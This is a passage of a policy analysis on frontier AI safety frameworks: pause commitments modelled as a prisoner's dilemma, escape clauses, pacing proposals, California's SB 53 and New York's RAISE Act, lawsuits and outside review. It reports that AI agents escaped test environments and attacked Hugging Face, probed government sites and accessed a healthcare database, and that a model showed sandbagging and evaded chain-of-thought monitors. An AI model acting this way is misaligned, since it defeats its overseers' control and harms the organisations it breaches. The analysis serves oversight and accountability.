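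In both cases, the government benefits from its promise before it has to keep it, because the promise changes what other people expect. By then, keeping the promise would only leave the government worse off, so even an honest, far-sighted government may break it.

A developer can gain from promising to pause even if it would later gain from breaking that promise. Suppose, in invented units, that the promise brings a developer 5 in recruits and public trust, and that the developer would lose 8 by keeping it. If there is a 30 percent chance that a model ever reaches the threshold, the expected loss is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is less than the gain of 5, so the promise is worth making. If a model does reach the threshold, the developer has already received most of the 5 and would lose the full 8 by pausing. It will keep its promise only if it would lose even more by breaking it, for instance through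 staff departures or lawsuits.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years. AI developers can change their frameworks much faster. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows a new version to take effect on the day the company publishes it.

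### A game with two developers

Slower revisions would make a developer more likely to keep its promise, but they would not change what its rivals do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that has reached a threshold. Each can either pause until its safeguards are ready or proceed. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, represent everything the developers care about.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
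| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains by proceeding whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 1 each, when each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the AI companies in July.

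Suppose A promises to pause regardless of what B does. If B believes the promise, B proceeds and gets 4, while A gets 0. A could get 1 instead by breaking its promise and proceeding. If B expects A to do that, B still proceeds, because it would get 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. Either both developers proceed, or A keeps its promise and gets the worst result in the table.

Making the promise unbreakable would not help A, because B's best response would be to take advantage of it. By contrast, a government that could bind itself never to build levees would get what it wanted, because people would stay off the flood plain.

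A can instead promise to pause if B pauses. If B makes the same promise and each can see at once what the other is doing, either both pause and get 3 or both proceed and get 1, so both prefer to pause. If B refuses and proceeds, A proceeds too and gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by pausing alone. The arrangement can still fail if each developer waits for the other to pause first, because both can then proceed without breaking their promises. They need to agree on a starting date, or one of them has to be willing to pause first.

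In practice, checking takes time. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and a cheating developer gets 4 a month until its rival notices after *k* months, then 1 a month from then on. Let δ be the chance, each month, that the race is still open the month after, meaning that neither developer has gained a lead the other cannot recover from. The expected totals are:

- Pausing honestly: 3 / (1 − δ)
- Cheating: (4 − 3δ<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − δ)

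Developers do at least as well by being honest when δ<sup>k</sup> is at least one third. This gives the rival up to 10 months to notice cheating if δ is 0.9, 3 months if it is 0.7, and one month if it is 0.5. Automated AI research could lower δ, since even a short secret lead might become decisive, and developers would then need faster checks as progress sped up.

The result depends on several assumptions:

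- There are only two developers. A third that ignored the agreement could overtake both.
- Pausing alone is worse for a developer than both proceeding.
- Each developer can verify what the other is doing and can resume work quickly.
- Nobody else responds to a pause, including governments, customers and the public.
- Nobody knows when the race will end. If both knew the last month, each would cheat in it, because the other would have no time to respond. Expecting that, each would also cheat in the month before, and so on back to the start.

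### Anthropic's collective action argument

Anthropic bases its current policy on a collective action argument that no single developer can keep the overall risk low. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

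The game supports part of this argument, since a developer that promises to pause whatever its rivals do gives them a chance to overtake it. But the game's payoffs measure only how the developers fare, while Anthropic's claim is about the safety of the whole world. Anthropic could lose its lead by pausing and still make everyone else safer.

Suppose two developers each create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming year, or about 4 percent together. If one pauses and its share disappears, total risk rises only if the other's more than doubles. That could happen if the remaining developer felt less pressure to be careful, or if useful safety research stopped. Anthropic's policy gives reasons to expect some increase but does not estimate how large it would be.

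The argument also weakens as the danger grows. If proceeding together would probably end in disaster, it might be worth −2 to each developer instead of 1. A developer whose rival was going ahead would then do better to pause, which is worth 0, than to proceed too. A company that believed the danger was this serious could not use the game to justify continuing.

The best reply to Anthropic drops the assumption that nobody else responds to a pause. A developer that stops could persuade a rival to stop too, or a government to require the rival to stop. If the chance of this is *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* on average, while proceeding is worth 1 if the rival also proceeds. Pausing is then better than proceeding if *q* is more than one third.

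A short pause can be worthwhile with a much lower chance of success. Suppose A stops for two months of a twelve-month race and resumes if nobody follows. Proceeding throughout would give A 12. If the pause works, A gets nothing for two months and then 3 a month for ten months, for a total of 30. If it fails, A gets 10. A is better off pausing if 30*q* + 10(1 − *q*) is greater than 12, which requires *q* to be above 10 percent. This assumes that A does not permanently lose its place in the race by stopping for two months.

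Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Still, they agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the Risk Reports and Roadmap that came with it.

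The events of 2026 offer a partial test. In late September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers. But Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" despite the pause, saying that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China.

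Anthropic's November pause is further evidence of imitation, and it covered more than the general release of new models. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Anthropic cited safety and security concerns, so it may have paused even if OpenAI had not. But two leading developers each stopped some training within about ten weeks, which counts against the idea that competition makes any pause impossible.

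### Escape clauses

Most developers with strict promises have included an exception in case rivals behave badly. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's exception grew from a 2023 footnote, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The footnote's example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI itself would help to prevent the catastrophe.

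Version 2 broadened this considerably by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Because of this clause, even the old commitment to pause was never fully unconditional, although many readers thought it was and Anthropic did not correct them.

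OpenAI's marginal-risk clause applies only after another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" this. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

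OpenAI's trigger is stricter than the one in Anthropic's version 2 because it requires that a rival has already acted, not just that it seems about to. If two developers could each relax their safeguards based on a forecast of what the other would do, both might do so out of fear before either had built anything dangerous.

The conditions are weaker than they look. A company that must only be more careful than one particular rival can lower its safeguards almost to that rival's level, so the least careful developer can determine how far everyone else may lower theirs. The condition about overall risk also applies to each company separately. Suppose a rival's reckless release creates a 1 percent annual risk of severe harm, and ten other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.1 percentage points. Each company can call its contribution small, but together they double the risk.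 OpenAI avoids this problem in its capability thresholds by comparing models with the tools of 2021, but the marginal-risk clause reintroduces it for safeguards.

Anthropic's current policy replaces its escape clause with three commitments about competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one past the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
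| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
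| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise to match careful competitors is close to "I pause if you pause". But it applies only when there is strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive company can keep it from taking effect. If every developer adopted the same wording, each could also wait for the others to show their safeguards first.

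Anthropic has not committed to pausing in the case that worries it most, a close race against careless rivals. It says only that it would "strongly consider" doing so. If the company goes ahead partly because other developers already create a high risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

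Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also changes the starting point. Under the old one, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. This matters because a developer seldom knows much about its rivals' unreleased models, and the new policy, unlike the old one, does not call for strong safeguards when the evidence is unclear.

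### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Even a firm commitment has no effect if the developer never declares that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic gave this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds, because reaching them would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

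Suppose declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would cost a developer 8 in delay and new safeguards. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that someone exposes the problem, at a cost of 10, so silence costs only 2 on average. The developer can respond to this incentive without lying, by ordering another round of tests or reading an ambiguous word in the threshold narrowly.

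An escape clause similarly gives a company that wants to proceed a reason to argue that its model adds little to the existing risk, even when it adds a lot.

Outside evaluators with access to the model could counter the incentive to stay silent. If they raised the chance of exposure to 90 percent, the expected cost of silence would rise to 9, more than the cost of declaring. A developer can also make declaring less expensive by building safeguards early. OpenAI's findings of High capability fit this pattern, since they became routine once the company could reuse its safeguards. A third remedy is the "cannot rule out" rule, under which a developer would save no money by staying silent.

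Anthropic made it easier to declare that it had met a capability threshold by removing most of the consequences of doing so. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, a finding that might have forced it to stop under the old policy. This is some evidence that companies are more candid when candor has fewer consequences, although Anthropic also had legal reasons not to mislead investors. But such a declaration gives the public little protection beyond the warning itself.

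OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though its framework called for a halt in development at that level, which shows that a company will sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold even when doing so could disrupt its work. But OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run by then, and it released the model two days later, so the declaration may have disrupted its work less than the framework's wording suggests.

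### Proposals to slow down together

Developers could try to agree on a common pace if it is hard for one company to keep a promise alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a common pace, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

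In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it independently. Both features match what the game requires, though they stressed that such a framework should not replace government action.

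That same month, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. He also said OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic on outside evaluators, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

Competition law may prevent AI companies from coordinating a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They claim that a slowdown could harm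 paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026).

Even an unsuccessful suit could discourage cooperation. In the game, each developer gains 2 if both pause instead of both proceeding. If each expected fines and legal fees from the agreement to exceed 2, neither would want to join.

In October, Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one. In November, Jakub Pachocki proposed basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that his shared metric would be perplexity, which is calculated directly from that loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average,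 as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words or word fragments.

OpenAI made its fullest proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman. The proposal would limit how capable AI may become relative to people, and raise the limits as human abilities and confidence in safety grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to be of how well people can monitor a model, and would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold.

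OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and says that pausing its own training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. But its proposal does not specify the level of the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). His description is fair until the companies agree on a number, though it is too harsh on the idea of common thresholds.

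A few hours earlier, Anthropic's Amodei had proposed a more exact rule, a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Regulators could extend the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Amodei thinks two weeks is enough to prevent the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends.

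The length of the wait limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 60-to-90-day wait would allow only four to six such cycles a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement describes a new generation every four weeks, or 13 a year, so the 14-day wait in Anthropic's trial would not by itself keep progress below that speed.

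Such a rule would also be hard to verify. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers used the model the day after training ended. Amodei's plan includes independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, which could help.

Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits on frontier AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Axios. Their support makes a joint arrangement more plausible, but calling for limits is much easier than observing them while a rival does not. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Limits that apply only to the most capable models would mostly bind the companies proposing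 them, which weakens that charge. The charge would be stronger if the audits were so expensive that smaller companies could not catch up.

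## Outside review and the law

Outsiders can hold a developer to its framework only if the framework is worded clearly enough to show what would violate it, they can find out what the developer did, and someone has the power to penalize violations. Before 2026, American developers wrote, interpreted and enforced their frameworks themselves. California has since made it illegal for the largest developers to ignore their own frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but neither state decides how strict those frameworks must be.

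### What the laws require

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

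The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

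The law requires each developer to describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but it doesn't set any itself. A company could therefore comply by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. But a company that publishes a strict threshold and then ignores it breaks the law.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. If this rule had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 and explained the change as late as June 13. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

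Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish but must keep the full versions for five years.

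New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so it was not yet binding in early December 2026. Much of it matches California's law word for word, including the 30-day rule, but New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

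New York also creates an office to run the law, which can write new reporting rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the Attorney General had set up a team to enforce the law. The bill as first introduced would have required developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that duty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

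The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code lists four risks they must consider: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It lets each developer define its own risk tiers.

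| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, for risks that the Code names |
| Notice of a change | New text and justification published within 30 days | New text and justification published within 30 days | Updated framework sent to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
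| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ enormously for a large company. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes and 3 percent of its annual revenue about every 11 days. A fine under SB 53 would therefore rarely outweigh the cost of delaying a major release. A lawsuit could still hurt the company more than the fine, since the state can demand internal documents, which customers may then read.

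These laws also give companies a reason to promise less. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, and a company can avoid breaking a rule by deleting it first and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Ziosi et al. (2026) stress in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect how other states and countries govern AI.

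### Why developers keep two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. It applies the relevant parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has separate compliance documents for a similar reason. It writes that it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on its most important measures against catastrophe instead of growing to cover every legal obligation.

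The laws use different definitions. In its governance framework, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 100 people would meet this definition but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Yet the governance framework's upper tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks are nearly identical to the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, so OpenAI did not lower its thresholds in response to the much lower definition of harm.

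Keeping two documents also limits what the state can enforce, although neither company gives this as a reason for doing so. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its governance framework. Several important promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework, which makes them harder to enforce under that law.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Governance framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model at the top level | OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI must not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no duty to halt development |
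| Automated AI research | Thresholds based on the speed of research | Part of loss of control, with no measure of speed |
| Loss of control | No category of its own | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Included, but without tiers |
| Marginal-risk clause | Yes | No |

OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August, and whether this broke its duty to halt is open to dispute. The question would hardly arise under the governance framework, which mainly covers models OpenAI has released and covers internal models only "in some cases". The framework also leaves outside testing optional, because OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from independent experts.

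The legal document is stronger in some ways. OpenAI promises to record material changes and the reasons for them in a changelog, and to show them to a committee of its board. If it finds that it has departed from the EU Code, it must write a plan to correct the departure. The Preparedness Framework has no comparable rule.

Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences. California prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the company would slow or stop work it could not make safe, "as required per our preparedness framework" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). If OpenAI knowingly did the opposite, the state's Attorney General could argue that this statement misled the public, even though the promise itself is in a voluntary framework.

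### The accusation over missing risk tiers

OpenAI had already denied an accusation that it violated SB 53 with its February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the broader allegation that the company had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any major model released since May (the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra).

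OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework and described the governance framework as explaining how its practices fit the law.

The missing labels make little practical difference for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3, but it has no tiers for manipulation.

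The accusation is much stronger on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. A model is in Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI's sandbagging experiments are evidence that Astra meets the second condition, but the company did not publish a conclusion about Astra's tier.

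OpenAI could point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 also requires a developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have summarized the result. If it made no such assessment, it would have to show that its framework allowed it to skip one of the four risks it names. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, but a watchdog's analysis is not a legal finding, and the Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53.

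### Lawsuits under older laws

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face incident. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping the test environment.

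California accuses OpenAI of both endangering and misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured people that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. In announcing the suit, the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

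The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

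Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

New York's law may have the same gap. Under its final text, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, a loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident also qualifies if it results from a catastrophic risk that has become real, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. New York could require a report only if it could show such deception outside a test designed to provoke it.

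OpenAI now supports a rule that would close part of this gap. Lehane wrote that a company should have to promptly notify another organization in writing if a model under development or evaluation breaches that organization's security and gains significant access to its systems. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have been entitled to a notice.

Private groups cannot sue under SB 53, so they have also turned to older laws. On November 12, four nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, such as an AI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

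Neither lawsuit had produced a ruling by early December. Both concern the companies' conduct and its effects on other people, so the plaintiffs may be able to win without proving that a model crossed a threshold or that a company broke its framework. The laws behind such suits can apply even to a company with a weak framework, but usually only after the conduct has begun, whereas a framework should prevent it.

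### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

A prosecutor who wants to show that a developer ignored its thresholds needs to know what the developer's tests found. Much of that evidence is confidential, so Anthropic has arranged for outsiders to read less redacted versions of its Risk Reports. The company must obtain an outside review if a report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
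- Its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, which may be private. If it doesn't, Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model without one. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review but treats this as an experiment because there are no established organizations or procedures for it.

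It is unclear whether the first condition now applies. Anthropic's November finding that it had met this threshold was not based on any existing model's abilities, so the company could argue that it has no "highly capable" model yet. That would defeat much of the rule's purpose, since outside review would be optional just as AI began to speed up the company's research dramatically.

Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and to know how those tests can mislead. The people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic either. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. The Trust must approve the choice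 of reviewer.

A reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, then says where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. Anthropic may remove material from the reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details but can otherwise publish their criticisms freely.

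Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. The public may therefore wait 37 days after the board gets the report to read the comments, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. If OpenAI had used this schedule for Astra, starting from its first warning, the review could have come out after the release. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish outside reviews before the board sees the report, which would give the reviewer more influence.

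METR reviewed two of Anthropic's Risk Reports and raised substantial doubts both times about the company's argument on automated research. Without these reviews, outsiders would have had little basis for such doubts. But METR could not require Anthropic to change its conclusion, and readers still cannot check most of the confidential evidence.

California may help with the shortage of qualified reviewers. By September 2026, its legislature had passed SB 813, which would create a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both, although Lehane wrote that the company would prefer the federal government to require such assessments. He also conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for now.

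### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes can study some risks better than private reviewers can. For nuclear weapons, for example, much of the necessary information is classified. Government testers also do not need to win further contracts from developers. But the UK's AI Security Institute, the most prominent of these institutes, is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

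The institute's simulations of Astra's behavior were a useful check on OpenAI's more favorable results, but it published them after the model's release, too late to influence the original decision.

SB 53 does not require third-party tests before a release. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how much they were involved with each new model. It could comply by truthfully reporting that it had used none, unless it had promised in its own framework to use them.

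### Scoring the text and checking the conduct

Researchers can grade a published framework without access to the company. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its internal oversight. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent.

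The most common gaps were that companies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, did not specify capability thresholds for pausing development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks. METR's 2025 comparison looks more favorable on pausing because METR counted any wording that suggested a pause, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked for specific commitments.

Such scores help a developer find omissions that other companies have already fixed, but they depend on the choice of criteria, and some methods from older industries may not suit AI yet. A company that invented a precise probability of catastrophe could earn points for a number that nobody can estimate well. The scores also go out of date quickly. These were published before Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026.

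A high score also does not show that a company follows its framework, because the score is based only on the text. OpenAI would earn credit for its instruction to halt development at Critical, even if restarting its largest training run breached that instruction. Anthropic would earn no credit for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, because its policy did not require the restriction.

Checking compliance requires comparing the framework's text with internal records such as test dates, approvals and reports to the board. Anthropic promises to hire a third party to do this about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. A reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved a Risk Report on time even if the report badly underestimated the danger. Still, an outside reviewer could find lapses that the company had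 missed or left out in its own reviews.

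## Comparison with plan-driven and agile methods

Frontier AI frameworks borrow from both plan-driven and agile methods, and engineers have decades of experience with each and with attempts to combine them. In plan-driven work such as flight-control software, a company must meet objectives it did not choose, and a public authority decides whether the aircraft may fly. Many other software companies use agile methods and settle very little in advance. A reviewer who checks whether an AI developer followed its framework applies rules the developer wrote.

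### How plan-driven engineers decide

Plan-driven safety work starts by identifying hazards. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design, the manufacturer carries out a system safety assessment. FAA (2024) defines this as a structured process for identifying risks in the aircraft's systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements.

Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, engineers assess how a software failure could affect the aircraft, and the worst effect determines the level of rigor required.

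| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Significantly smaller safety margin or heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Slightly smaller safety margin or heavier workload | 26 | 2 |
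| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check means that someone other than the author verifies the work, though both may work for the same company.

Testing requirements become stricter as severity rises. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the outcome. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, and Level A requires at least 11 well-chosen tests of it. The company must also link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code not linked to a requirement.

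Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software's level and give the agency any supporting data it requests. A company that modifies approved software has to analyze what the change affects and repeat the necessary checks. Companies may also propose a different method. The matching European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows an alternative only if it is equally safe and the regulator approves it for that product.

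Aviation also uses numerical limits on risk. In the best-known one, each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident may occur at most once per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from failures of aircraft systems, divided among about 100 such conditions in a large aircraft (10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>).

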